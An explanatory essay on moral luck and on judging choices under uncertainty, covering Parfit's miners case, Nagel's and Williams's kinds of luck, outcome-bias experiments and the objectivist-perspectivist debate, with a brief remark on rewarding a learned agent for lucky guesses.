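# Moral luck and feasible standards of success for agents under uncertainty

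## The problem of doing the best thing by luck

A standard of success, or norm, is a rule for telling when a choice, action or belief has gone well. "Choose the best option" and "keep your promises" are both examples. An agent (whoever does the choosing, acting or believing) often lacks some of the facts that determine whether a standard is met, and can then meet it only by luck. A related problem in ethics is moral luck, the dependence of our moral judgement of a person on things outside that person's control. Philosophers often introduce the problem of meeting a standard only by luck with a story about a flooding mine.

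Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, A or B, and the water is rising. A rescuer has to act before she can find out which shaft they are in, and her evidence makes both equally likely. She has enough sandbags to block one shaft completely. If she blocks the miners' shaft, all ten live. If she blocks the empty one, the water runs into the other and all ten drown. If she blocks neither, each shaft fills halfway and nine of the ten live, whichever shaft they are in.

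| Choice | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The last column gives each option's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If each life saved counts as one unit, blocking shaft A has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and so does blocking shaft B. Blocking neither has an expected value of ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9. Blocking one shaft saves either ten miners or none, so the 5 is an average. Over a hundred such floods, a rescuer who always blocked one shaft would save about 500 of the 1,000 miners, and a rescuer who always blocked neither would save 900. Losses are subtracted. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives the example of an act with a ½ chance of saving twenty people and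 a ⅕ chance of causing five deaths, which has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9.

### Why the case is puzzling

Suppose that the miners are in shaft A. One rescuer blocks A on a hunch and saves all ten. Another, with the same evidence, blocks neither shaft and saves nine. The first rescuer did what was best. The second knowingly did less than the best, because she knew that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten, though she could not tell which. Yet the second rescuer seems to have chosen well, while the first seems to have gambled with ten lives and been lucky. Parfit writes that, on the evidence, the rescuer ought to block neither shaft, even though this act is "certain to be objectively wrong".

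Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it as obvious that she should block neither. They expect most moral theories to agree, whether a theory judges acts by their results, by duties or by the character of a good person, although they allow that some extreme view might not. Their support for the judgement is intuition, but it does not seem to depend on any one moral theory.

Telling the rescuer to do whatever is most likely to be best doesn't solve the problem, because blocking A and blocking B each have an even chance of being best and blocking neither has none. That rule leaves out how bad the outcome is when a gamble fails. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a driver at a blind crossing on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably best, but the driver still ought to slow down. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the answer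 could change, even though the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. Likewise, if blocking neither shaft saved only four, guessing would have the higher expected value, 5 against 4, although blocking neither would still rank between blocking the right shaft and blocking the wrong one.

Someone who wants to keep the simple standard "choose the best" might reply that the second rescuer acted wrongly but is blameless. This reply has some merit, because we can judge that an act turned out badly without blaming the person who did it. Parfit mentions the utilitarian claim that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child, which sounds absurd only if we read it as blaming them for an outcome they could not have foreseen.

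But "blameless" is too weak a word for the rescuer who saves nine. In *Perspectives and Good Dispositions*, Lasonen-Aarnio compares her with someone who panics, blocks a shaft at random and happens to pick the empty one, so that ten people drown. His panic may well excuse him, in which case he is blameless too, but only she chose well. To capture that difference, we need a standard by which her choice counts as a success of some kind, beyond the categories of blame and excuse.

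### Where the case comes from

Kolodny and MacFarlane took the miners from Parfit's draft, which cites a note in Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). In Regan's example, two people each choose whether to push a button without knowing what the other will do. Matching choices produce ten units of value and mismatched ones produce nothing, but one person also has an override that guarantees nine. Parfit kept the numbers and replaced the other person's unknown choice with the miners' unknown location. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) credits Kolodny and MacFarlane's 2010 article with the renewed attention to the story.

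That article was about logic and language. Its starting point is that four natural thoughts about the mine seem to conflict:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, we ought to block B.
4. They are in A or they are in B.

The last three appear to entail that either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the first. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", is always valid. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) also gives up the rule, but uses a different account of what words like "ought" mean. Lasonen-Aarnio leaves the meaning of "ought" aside and uses the mine to ask how one should evaluate the rescuer's choice, a question that a settled theory of the word would not answer by itself.

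### Three kinds of standard

An agent's perspective is how things seem to the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of the agent's beliefs, experiences, evidence, knowledge or something else. The rescuer's perspective includes the flood, the sandbags and the even odds, but not where the miners are. A perspective can also mislead. If several normally reliable people had told her that the miners were in B, her perspective would favour B even if all ten men were in A.

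A disposition here is a way of choosing, acting or believing that would lead to particular choices across many possible cases. People can be disposed to wear a seat belt on every car journey. Wearing one only on the journeys that end in a crash would be more convenient and just as safe, but, as Lasonen-Aarnio points out, nobody can be disposed to do that. A disposition is feasible if the agent could have it and exercise it in the situation at hand, given the limits of the agent's mind.

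Objectivists hold that whether a choice goes well depends on the facts, whether or not the agent can know them. By this standard, the rescuer who blocks the correct shaft on a hunch succeeds, and the one who blocks neither shaft fails.

**Perspectivism.** Perspectivists hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the agent's perspective. In the most popular version, the agent ought to maximise expected value as judged from that perspective. By this standard, the rescuer succeeds by blocking neither shaft and fails by blocking one on a hunch, even if all ten miners survive.

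Feasibilists hold that an agent's success depends on whether they chose in one of the best feasible ways. No feasible way of choosing would lead the rescuer to always block the shaft the miners are in, so the best feasible ways lead the rescuer to block neither shaft.

Much moral theory has traditionally been objectivist. Spelman observes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* that consequentialism, for instance, has usually required agents to maximise value, rather than to do what they believe, or have evidence to believe, will maximise it. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* describes a doctor whose drug will in fact cure her patient, although everything she is in a position to know suggests that it will kill him. Objectivism implies that she ought to give him the drug, while perspectivism implies that she ought not to.

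The same split appears when we evaluate beliefs. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads in the next room, and a person outside knows only that someone tossed it. She should believe that it landed heads by an objectivist standard of true belief, but suspend judgement by a standard based on her evidence.

Perspectivism and feasibilism are easy to confuse because they agree about the mine. The rescuer doesn't know where the miners are, and this ignorance also prevents her from making her choice depend on their location. A feasibilist can also keep objectivist standards. In *The Prescriptive and the Hypological*, Lasonen-Aarnio keeps a standard such as "choose the best" as an account of what success is, and adds a second standard for how the agent went about choosing.

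### Two questions about luck

The word "luck" covers two different worries about the mine. One is about what people deserve when results depend on chance, which is the subject of the moral luck debate. Suppose two rescuers each block shaft A on a hunch, in mines that are identical except that the miners are in shaft A in the first and shaft B in the second. The first rescuer saves ten people and the second drowns ten, though nothing within their control was different. The debate is about whether the second rescuer deserves more blame.

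The other question is whether meeting a standard can itself be a fluke. The rescuer whose hunch was right met the standard "choose the best", but seems to deserve no credit for it. One can think this without taking a view on whether the unlucky rescuer deserves more blame. The question also comes up where blame hardly matters. For example, a person who correctly guesses that a coin landed heads, and comes to believe it, has a true belief by fluke. Lasonen-Aarnio declines to explain this kind of luck as a lack of control, partly because it is hard to see how an account based on control would apply to beliefs at all.

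Such flukes also happen in cases that don't involve rescues or counting lives. Lasonen-Aarnio describes a careless borrower who has promised to return a book but has forgotten which one it was. He pulls one at random from shelves full of other people's books, and it happens to be the right one, so he keeps his promise by luck. A careful borrower might keep the book in its own place on the shelf and check the cover before handing it back, but still return the wrong book because a trickster has swapped the covers.

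The same philosopher, now writing as Maria Lasonen, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible* (2026) that on any plausible standard of moral rightness, there are situations in which a person can do the right thing only by luck. If she is right, replacing "choose the best" with a standard tied to the agent's perspective will not remove the problem, because it will arise for the new standard too. Her claim is much more controversial than the verdict on the miners, and it needs its own argument.

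### Who needs such a standard

Anyone who judges conduct after the event needs a standard that distinguishes good decisions from lucky ones. A judge who looks only at the number of survivors will rank a rescuer who guessed correctly which shaft to block above one who blocked neither, and may encourage the next rescuer to guess.

Advisers also need a standard. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine a rescuer who concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows that the miners are in A and tells her that she ought to block A instead. The adviser seems to be right and to disagree with her. But the rescuer's answer was correct given the information she had, so it is unclear what they disagree about until we know which standard each is using.

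The designer of an agent trained by machine learning faces the question before anything has happened. Suppose the designer rewards the agent with one point for each miner saved. In any flood where the agent guesses correctly, guessing earns ten points and blocking neither shaft earns nine.

The first step in setting and applying a standard is to separate the result, the act and the person, because a verdict on one is easily mistaken for a verdict on another. The next is to choose whether to judge by the facts or by the agent's information, and to test whether agents can keep track of their own information. After that, one can apply a standard based on what is feasible, check it against hard cases, and decide when an agent deserves credit for a success. For a learned agent, the designer then has to choose what to compare it with, avoid training signals that reward luck, and judge it from its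 test runs.

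## Separate the result, the act and the person

Lara and Ursula each drive home drunk. They are equally drunk and equally indifferent to other people's safety, and each has a 98% chance of getting home without incident and a 2% chance of killing someone. Lara gets home, but Ursula runs over and kills a child. Most of us would blame Ursula more. In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, Frick adapts this case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel.

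That reaction combines several judgements. A child's death is clearly a worse result than a safe journey, but it is less clear that Ursula acted worse than Lara, is a worse person or deserves more blame. Philosophers call judgements of states of affairs axiological, judgements of right and wrong acts deontic, and judgements of character aretaic (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Luck*, 2004). Most of the moral luck debate is about responsibility, praise and blame.

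### The control principle

According to the control principle, we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. The principle implies that we should not assess two people differently if the only differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.

The principle fits many of our reactions. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that someone pushed her, you will probably stop blaming her. But it doesn't fit our reaction to Lara and Ursula, since neither controlled whether a child was in the road. We also tend to blame a murderer more than someone whose intended victim tripped just as the bullet arrived. American criminal law generally punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, prescribes the same punishment for some attempts as for the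 completed crimes.

Nagel defined moral luck by how we actually judge people. Hill (2022), in *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy*, objects that we often blame people by mistake. On his definition, moral luck exists only if factors beyond people's control change how much praise or blame they deserve, so the fact that we blame Ursula more doesn't by itself show that it exists.

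Control is also different from intention. Hill imagines two hunters who fire into the air to celebrate a motor race. One bullet kills a hiker and the other lands harmlessly. Neither hunter intended to hurt anyone, but both chose to fire, so we can blame both for recklessness, and the same is true of the drivers.

### Nagel's four kinds of luck

Nagel argued that blaming people only for their intentions and choices would not save the control principle, because luck affects those too. He distinguished four kinds of luck.

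Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out. The two drivers are one example. Another is a case where two people forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in front of the car.

Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations people face. Nagel's example is a man who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany. If his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929, he might have led a blameless life there. Someone who did move might have collaborated if he had stayed in Germany.

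Constitutive luck is luck in the traits a person has. Genes and upbringing may make a man so cowardly that he runs away instead of saving his child. We blame him for running, and perhaps for the cowardice too, though he chose neither his genes nor his upbringing.

Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what people do. If the past and the laws of nature settled years ago that Ursula would drive drunk that night, her choice depended on things she never controlled. This is the traditional problem of free will. Some philosophers think the category is redundant, because luck in circumstances and constitution already covers it.

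If we set aside everything on this list, little seems left to judge. Nagel concluded that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink to an "extensionless point". So anyone who uses the control principle to excuse Ursula from extra blame has to explain why it doesn't also excuse her from blame for driving drunk.

### Gauguin and the lorry driver

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976, in an exchange of papers with Nagel, but his main example raises a different problem. A painter, loosely based on Gauguin, leaves his family to develop his art. Williams suggests that only becoming a great painter could justify his decision. The painter can't know whether he will succeed when he leaves, so any justification would be retrospective and depend partly on luck.

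The puzzle about the drivers is how two equally bad choices could deserve different amounts of blame, while the puzzle about Gauguin is whether a choice can be neither justified nor unjustified until its results are known. In a later postscript, Williams accepted that resistance to luck is built into morality. He concluded that morality therefore can't be the supreme value, because we also judge lives and decisions in ways that depend on luck.

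One can resist the Gauguin example by judging his paintings separately from his decision. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, imagines someone who is glad that the United States had a Democratic administration in the early 1960s and believes that electoral fraud made it possible. They can think that the fraud was wrong. Similarly, we can be glad that Gauguin's paintings exist and still think he shouldn't have left his family.

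Williams could reply that the decision was rationally justified even if it was morally wrong. David Enoch objects with the example of a basketball coach choosing who takes the last shot of a tied game. We judge how rational her choice was by the probabilities available to her, whether or not the shot goes in. This standard seems right for the coach, who has seen her players take many shots. Gauguin has much less to go on in estimating his chance of greatness, but this seems to make his decision a gamble on poor evidence, and doesn't show that winning the gamble justifies it.

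Williams also described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander and may want to do something for the family. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. We would try to console the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he got over it too easily.

Hill argues that we shouldn't treat agent-regret as a mild form of the blame that Ursula deserves, because the presence of fault makes the cases too different to compare. He contrasts two surgeons who infect their patients by operating with unwashed hands, one in the 1700s, before anyone understood the cause of infections, and the other in 2021. Only the first surgeon has a good excuse, though he may still feel terrible about his patients. If Hill is right, we can learn little from the lorry driver's regret about whether Ursula deserves more blame than Lara.

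Rosebury attributes the driver's regret to uncertainty about whether he was at fault. A conscientious driver knows that his memory and senses are fallible and that he has an interest in believing himself innocent, so he should suspect that he was negligent in some way he hasn't noticed. This probably explains part of the feeling. But if a recording of the whole accident proved that he did nothing wrong, he would presumably still feel that he, unlike the bystanders, had killed a child. Susan Wolf's suggestion fits this case better. She describes a virtue, similar to generosity, of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's acts even when one isn't to blame for them.

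### Results as evidence of fault

Norvin Richards argues that results affect what we know about people, but not what they deserve. We rarely know exactly how careless or determined someone was, and a bad result is some evidence that they were at fault.

This evidence can be strong. Frick describes a third driver, Rita, who is so drunk that she has a 40% chance of killing someone, though she too gets home safely. Suppose that half of all drunk drivers are like Lara and Ursula, with a 2% risk, and half are like Rita. If we know only that a drunk driver killed someone, the probability that he was as drunk as Rita is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. If we know only that he got home, it is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.98), or about 38%. It would therefore be reasonable to think worse of the driver who killed someone, even if luck never affects what anyone deserves.

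Once we know how drunk each driver was, the result gives us no further evidence about the risk they took. Lara and Ursula are, by stipulation, equally drunk and equally indifferent. If we still think Ursula is more blameworthy, either we haven't fully taken in the stipulation or we are responding to something other than evidence.

Richards extends the argument to luck in circumstances. He thinks the man who moved to Argentina deserves to be judged for what he would have done in Germany, but that we treat him more gently because we can't be sure what that is. The argument is hard to extend to luck in character, because on this view character is what we want evidence about.

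Rosebury also denies that luck affects what people deserve, but he thinks we primarily judge acts, and judge character only through acts. We should judge an act by what the agent knew at the time and whether they had taken reasonable steps to find out more. The more serious the possible harm, the more care we can reasonably expect. Someone who sincerely believed that Hitler was a benefactor of humanity can therefore be culpable for failing to find out otherwise.

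Rosebury applies this to another of Nagel's examples, in which someone leaves a baby in the bath with the tap running. Nagel thought the person has done something awful if the baby drowns, but has merely been careless if it survives. Rosebury replies that the negligence is the same in both cases. When the baby drowns, it is "negligence multiplied by disaster", and the person's horror at the death mixes with self-reproach until the two are hard to tell apart.

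Michael Moore draws the opposite conclusion from the same feelings. We resent people more when they cause harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves, and he thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. The feelings alone can't prove either view. But Rosebury's account has the advantage of explaining why the person whose baby survives may still break into a cold sweat at the memory.

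### Responsible for more, or more responsible

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility, which is what a person is responsible for, from its degree, which is how responsible or blameworthy the person is. Ursula is responsible for a reckless drive and a death, and Lara only for a reckless drive. According to Zimmerman, they are equally blameworthy, because the death adds only to the scope of Ursula's responsibility.

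An argument by Matt Talbert (2024) supports separating the result of an act from the agent's blameworthiness. In one case, two assassins shoot a victim whom either shot would have killed. In another, the victim is hardier and dies only because both shots hit. Theories of causation differ on which pair of assassins contributed more to the death. Yet it seems odd that we should have to settle that question before judging how blameworthy an assassin is. If we don't have to, an assassin's causal contribution to the death makes no difference to the degree of blame, and it is hard to see how the death itself could.

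Zimmerman also applies his distinction to circumstances. The man in Argentina isn't responsible for any crimes, but if he would freely have collaborated in Germany, he is as blameworthy as the man who did. Zimmerman even allows that a timid man who walks away from an insult can be as blameworthy as a killer, if he would freely have killed if he weren't timid.

Few people will want to go that far. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, tells a story about Charles, who enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. Charles still has his job, but if he had lost it, he would have freely gambled away the family savings, though this would have been out of character. His wife Jan learns this from an angel and blames him for it. Charles would find her blame bewildering, because he thinks that gambling away one's savings is wrong, and he has neither done it nor planned to. Hartman admits that blame can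 be inappropriate even when its target is blameworthy, so the story doesn't prove Zimmerman wrong. But it's fairly good evidence against him, because Jan seems to be in as good a position to blame Charles as anyone could be.

Philip Swenson (2022) offers a less drastic way to make circumstantial luck fair. Alice passes a drowning child and rescues him, while Claire takes a similar walk and meets nobody. Suppose Alice had a 90% chance of rescuing him and earning 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance of failing and earning 90 units of blame. Her expected desert was 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's. Alice ends up deserving more praise, but her circumstances gave her no unfair advantage. These numbers are stipulated, however, and real opportunities may not balance this way.

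### Accepting moral luck

Hartman accepts that luck in results, circumstances and character can change how much blame people deserve. His main argument about results is directed at philosophers who accept luck in circumstances but deny it in results, which he describes as the most popular position. He imagines three assassins with the same plan and the same intention:

- Sneezy has a sneezing fit and can't take her shot.
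- Off-Target fires, but a bird catches the bullet.
- Bullseye fires and kills her target.

Anyone who accepts circumstantial moral luck can agree that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy because only Off-Target attempts a murder, even though only an allergy stopped Sneezy from doing the same. Hartman argues that Off-Target and Bullseye are related in a similar way. They have the same plans and nearly the same mental states, and differ mainly by luck. By analogy, Bullseye is probably more blameworthy than Off-Target.

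An obvious reply is that Off-Target and Bullseye freely do the same thing, while Sneezy does not. Hartman answers that this begs the question unless we have an independent reason to think that blame depends only on free acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a stronger reply, that Sneezy may be just as blameworthy as Off-Target because she was fully committed to the murder until the last moment. We are more confident that circumstances matter in the case of the collaborator and the man in Argentina, but those two have different plans and intentions, so their case is a poor analogy for two assassins who both fire.

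Hartman also explains why the drivers seem equal. Following John Greco, he distinguishes a person's moral record, the acts and results for which the person deserves praise or blame, from the person's moral worth, how good or bad the person is. Ursula has a worse record than Lara but is no worse a person. On Hartman's view, we notice that they are equally bad people and wrongly infer that they are equally blameworthy. Zimmerman would say that our mistake is to infer from the extra death that Ursula is more blameworthy. Hartman and Zimmerman accept the same facts about the drivers but disagree about whether the degree of blame depends on the death.

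Nyman (2024), in *Moral Principles*, raises a more general problem for people who deny moral luck. Ursula doesn't control which moral principles are true, but she is blameworthy partly because a true principle condemns reckless driving. So at least one factor beyond her control affects her blameworthiness. Anyone who denies that the child's position in the road can also affect it has to explain the difference.

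Nyman rejects the reply that moral principles are necessary truths while the child's position is an accident. She gives the case of an assassin whose bullet hits a bird. If you came to believe that God exists necessarily and necessarily willed the bird to be there, the bird's flight would be necessary too, but this hardly seems a reason to change your mind about how much blame the assassin deserves. She concedes that a sceptic who thinks nobody is ever responsible for anything can escape the challenge, though few deniers of moral luck would want to accept that view.

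One could also answer that Lara and Ursula are subject to the same principles, so those principles can't create a difference between them. Nyman replies that comparisons only illustrate moral luck, and that the problem is lack of control. Her reply has force against people who rely on the full control principle. Someone who claims only that the two drivers deserve equal blame could rely on the narrower rule about comparisons, but would need a separate argument for it, perhaps from fairness.

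### Experiments on judging by results

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions or monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave higher ratings after good results than after bad ones.

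In one example, a man could choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The gamble had the higher expected value, 0.8 × $300 = $240. According to a summary by the investment firm NewEdge Wealth, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on a scale from −30 to +30 when he won, and −6.5 when he got nothing. The students understood that they had all the relevant information he had, so it is hard to defend the 14-point gap by saying they reasonably inferred something hidden about the choice from its result.

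Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom rated several cases. In 2023, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, reported a preregistered online replication with 692 participants. The researchers compared ratings from separate groups so that participants could not compare one result with another. They found outcome bias in the same direction, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the replication as successful.

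These studies are mostly about the quality of decisions, and moral blame might work differently. In *Crime and Punishment*, Cushman (2008) varied what the people in his stories believed and wanted, and what harm they caused. Participants judged whether an act was wrong mainly by the person's beliefs and desires, but how much blame and punishment they thought the person deserved also depended on the harm. People without training in philosophy therefore seem to separate, to some extent, judging an act from blaming the person who did it.

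Kneer and Machery (2019) asked people to compare two agents whose situations differed only in the outcome. Participants tended to judge both equally blameworthy. When each participant read about only one agent, those who read about the more harmful outcome blamed the agent more. They also judged the agent more negligent, which statistically explained nearly all of the difference in blame. They may have inferred negligence from the harm. This would resemble hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more foreseeable once we know it happened.

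The finding gives Richards some support because it suggests that people treat results as evidence of fault even when they are poor evidence. It also undermines the assumption that people firmly believe luck in results affects how much blame someone deserves. Someone judging Ursula could reduce outcome bias by asking how they would have judged the same drive if it had ended safely. This may not remove the bias completely, since Baron and Hershey found it even among participants who rated several cases.

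We can't learn from these experiments what Lara and Ursula deserve, because everyone could blame Ursula more after a careful comparison and still be wrong. The experiments matter to the philosophical debate because many of its arguments start from intuitions about cases, and an intuition is weaker evidence if it comes from a mistaken belief about how negligent someone was.

### Separate verdicts on the two drivers

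Frick's solution is to separate how well each driver acted from how seriously each wronged other people. Ursula acted no worse than Lara, but she wronged someone far more seriously. The two are equally blameworthy if blame measures only fault. But if it measures the resentment that other people can justifiably feel, Ursula is more blameworthy, because the child's parents have more to resent than anyone Lara merely endangered.

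| What we are judging | Lara | Ursula | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Nobody is hurt | A child dies | No |
| Act | Drives drunk, with a 2% risk of killing someone | Drives drunk, with a 2% risk of killing someone | Yes |
| Character, so far as the drive reveals it | Indifferent to other people's safety | Indifferent to other people's safety | Yes |
| Scope of responsibility | Endangering people | Endangering people and killing a child | No |
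| Blame, as a measure of fault | Blameworthy | Equally blameworthy | Yes |
| Blame, as a measure of justified resentment | Less blameworthy | More blameworthy | No |

Hartman would reject the fifth row as an account of blame, because he thinks the death makes Ursula deserve more blame. A strict objectivist might reject the second row, which judges each act by its risk at the time. That row leaves open whether an act can be right by fluke, and the rows on blame leave open whether someone can be blameworthy without acting wrongly.

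If we based all the other verdicts on the first row, we would have to say that Rita and Lara drove equally well, because both got home and hurt nobody. But we should expect about 20 deaths in a thousand drives like Lara's and about 400 in a thousand like Rita's. We would also have to say that Ursula drove worse than Rita, although Rita put people in much more danger. Someone who used these verdicts to decide whose licence to take away would take Ursula's and let Rita keep hers.

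The difference in results still matters when we judge the two acts equally. Even if Ursula is no more blameworthy than Lara, she owes a family an apology and whatever amends she can make, and Lara does not.

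## Choose between the facts and the agent's information

The verdict that Lara and Ursula drove equally badly relies on the 2% risk each took. An objectivist could reply that only Ursula's drive killed a child, so hers was the worse act. To settle this, we have to decide which facts a standard for acts may depend on.

In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Peter Graham describes a case in which Gomez is looking for her wallet and Chen is standing by the light switch. All of Chen's beliefs and evidence suggest that flipping the switch would only turn on the light and help Gomez. In fact, someone has connected the switch to a bomb that would kill twenty people. Objectivists generally think it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, and perspectivists generally think it wouldn't.

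Graham divides the facts into an agent's subjective circumstances, which are the facts about how the world seems to the agent, and objective circumstances, which are all the other facts. Strict objectivism is the view that whether an act is wrong depends entirely on the agent's objective circumstances. Strict perspectivism, which Graham calls "subjectivism", is the view that it depends entirely on the subjective ones. He calls the view that it depends on both "ecumenism".

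Strict objectivism may go too far. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, points out that if ignorance never affected what we ought to do, it would seem that we never ought to learn anything. A sensible objectivist can allow that Chen's ignorance of the wiring is sometimes a reason to check it, while denying that this ignorance makes flipping the switch permissible.

### The case for objectivism

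When we are unsure what to do and a lot depends on the choice, we look for more information. We seem to be trying to find out what we ought to do, as though there were already an answer that we could get wrong on our current evidence. If the answer depended only on the information we have now, it is hard to see why we would need more.

Advice also seems to support objectivism. If a bystander who knew about the bomb shouted "You ought not to flip that switch!", Chen would think she had been mistaken. People also conclude afterward that they got their duty wrong. Spelman mentions an example from Dale Dorsey in which jurors convict a man of murder and later learn that someone framed him. They could truly say that they should not have convicted him, even if all their evidence supported the conviction.

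The opposing intuition is that Chen would do nothing wrong by turning on a light. Graham replies that objectivists can explain this intuition by separating wrongness from blame. If Graham leaves a cloakroom with your jacket because it is identical to his own, he violates your right to it, but nobody should resent him if he couldn't have known. Chen would be making the same kind of mistake, with much worse consequences. Graham adds that an objectivist can even blame Chen if she does the right thing and leaves the switch alone, because as far as she knows, she is refusing to help Gomez for no reason.

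This reply works for agents who don't realise that they are acting wrongly. It is less clear that it works for the rescuer who blocks neither mine shaft, because she knows that her choice isn't the best one.

### Jackson's three drugs

Frank Jackson (1991) described a case with the same structure as the mine case. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but won't completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, and Jill has no way to tell which is which.

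Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, relief 8, no change 0 and John's death −1,000. Suppose also that drug A has a 95% chance of relieving the complaint and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is then 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, whichever of the other drugs is the cure.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value | Probability of being the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
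| A | 7.6 on average | 7.6 on average | 7.6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 | ½ |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 | ½ |

Under the rule "do what is most probably best", Jill would give John drug B or C, accepting a 50% risk of killing him for a chance of clearing up his skin. As at the blind crossing, the rule leaves out how much is lost if the gamble fails. Expected value includes that loss, so it favours drug A.

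The exact value of John's death doesn't matter much in this version. Even if the wrong drug were harmless and useless, B's expected value would be only ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is less than A's 7.6. The value matters more if Jill has some evidence about which drug is the cure. If p is the probability that it is B, then B has a higher expected value than A only if 10p − 1,000(1 − p) is greater than 7.6, which requires p to be above about 99.76%. Under the rule "do what is most probably best", 51% would be enough.

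Objectivism implies that Jill ought to give whichever drug is the cure, and that she ought not to give A. Traditional objectivists such as G. E. Moore assumed that we can be guided by our justified beliefs about what is objectively right, even though they are sometimes false. Jill justifiably believes that A is definitely not the right drug. Kiesewetter argues that this makes objectivism dangerous as well as unhelpful. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. If Jill is a rational objectivist, she will therefore intend not to give A, which leaves only the two drugs that might kill John.

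Restricting the relevant facts to those that some human being could know would not solve the problem, because Jill might know that somebody knows which drug is the cure. She would then still have to conclude that she ought not to give A. Judith Jarvis Thomson, a long-standing objectivist, later adopted roughly this restriction.

### Graham's reply: some wrongs are worse than others

Graham accepts that blocking neither shaft and giving drug A are both wrong. But he thinks wrongness comes in degrees, and that a morally conscientious person, someone especially concerned to avoid acting wrongly, cares more about avoiding grave wrongs than slight ones. Such a person will knowingly do something slightly wrong to avoid the risk of doing something terrible. Thomas Hurka describes this as minimising the expected serious wrongness of one's act, instead of the probability of acting wrongly.

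We can measure the wrongness of a choice by how far its result falls short of the best available result. In the mine, blocking neither shaft always falls short by one life, while blocking shaft A has an expected shortfall of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 lives. For Jill, drug A falls short of a cure by 2 if it works and by 10 if it doesn't, so its expected shortfall is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4. For drug B, the expected shortfall is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1,010 = 505.

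Each shortfall is 10 minus the value of the result, so the drug with the smallest expected shortfall also has the highest expected value. If wrongness is measured this way, a conscientious objectivist and a perspectivist who maximises expected value would always treat John the same way. They disagree only about whether Jill acts wrongly when she gives him drug A.

Spelman thinks our use of the phrase "moral obligation" can settle this. If Jill gave A and later learned that B was the cure, she might say that she should have given B, but not that she had violated a moral obligation, or even that she had failed to satisfy one. Spelman concludes that Jill had no obligation to give B. Graham could reply that "violated" sounds like an admission of guilt, and that Jill is reluctant to use it because she isn't to blame. This seems a fair reply about "violated", but it is less convincing about "failed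 to satisfy".

A blog post, *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), questions whether a good person's ultimate concern is to avoid acting wrongly. Suppose that tomorrow you will be able to help someone a lot, help a little or do nothing, and you know from experience that you will wrongly help only a little. Then you learn that you may lose the ability to help at all, through no fault of your own. If you lost it, you would do nothing wrong tomorrow.

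Suppose that helping a lot is worth 10 and helping a little is worth 4. If you keep your options, you will produce 4 and fall short of the best by 6. If you lose them, you will produce nothing, but you won't fall short because nothing better will be available. Someone who only wanted to minimise wrongdoing would hope to lose them, but a conscientious person surely wouldn't. Expected value and expected wrongness favour different outcomes here because losing your options changes the best available result, whereas in Jill's case one of the drugs is a cure whatever she prescribes.

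The objection shows that we care about people more than about our own record, and an objectivist can agree. The objection is harder for Graham to answer, because he bases his argument on the conscientious person's concern about wrongness. *Subjectivism and the morally conscientious person's concern to avoid acting wrongly* (2024) uses the same concern in a newer argument against strict perspectivism.

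Graham's reply shows that objectivists needn't gamble with John's life, but it commits him to accepting that Jill can know an act is wrong and still be right, in some sense, to choose it. Learning that A is wrong doesn't help her decide which drug to prescribe until she also knows how wrong the alternatives might be.

### Where perspectivism came from

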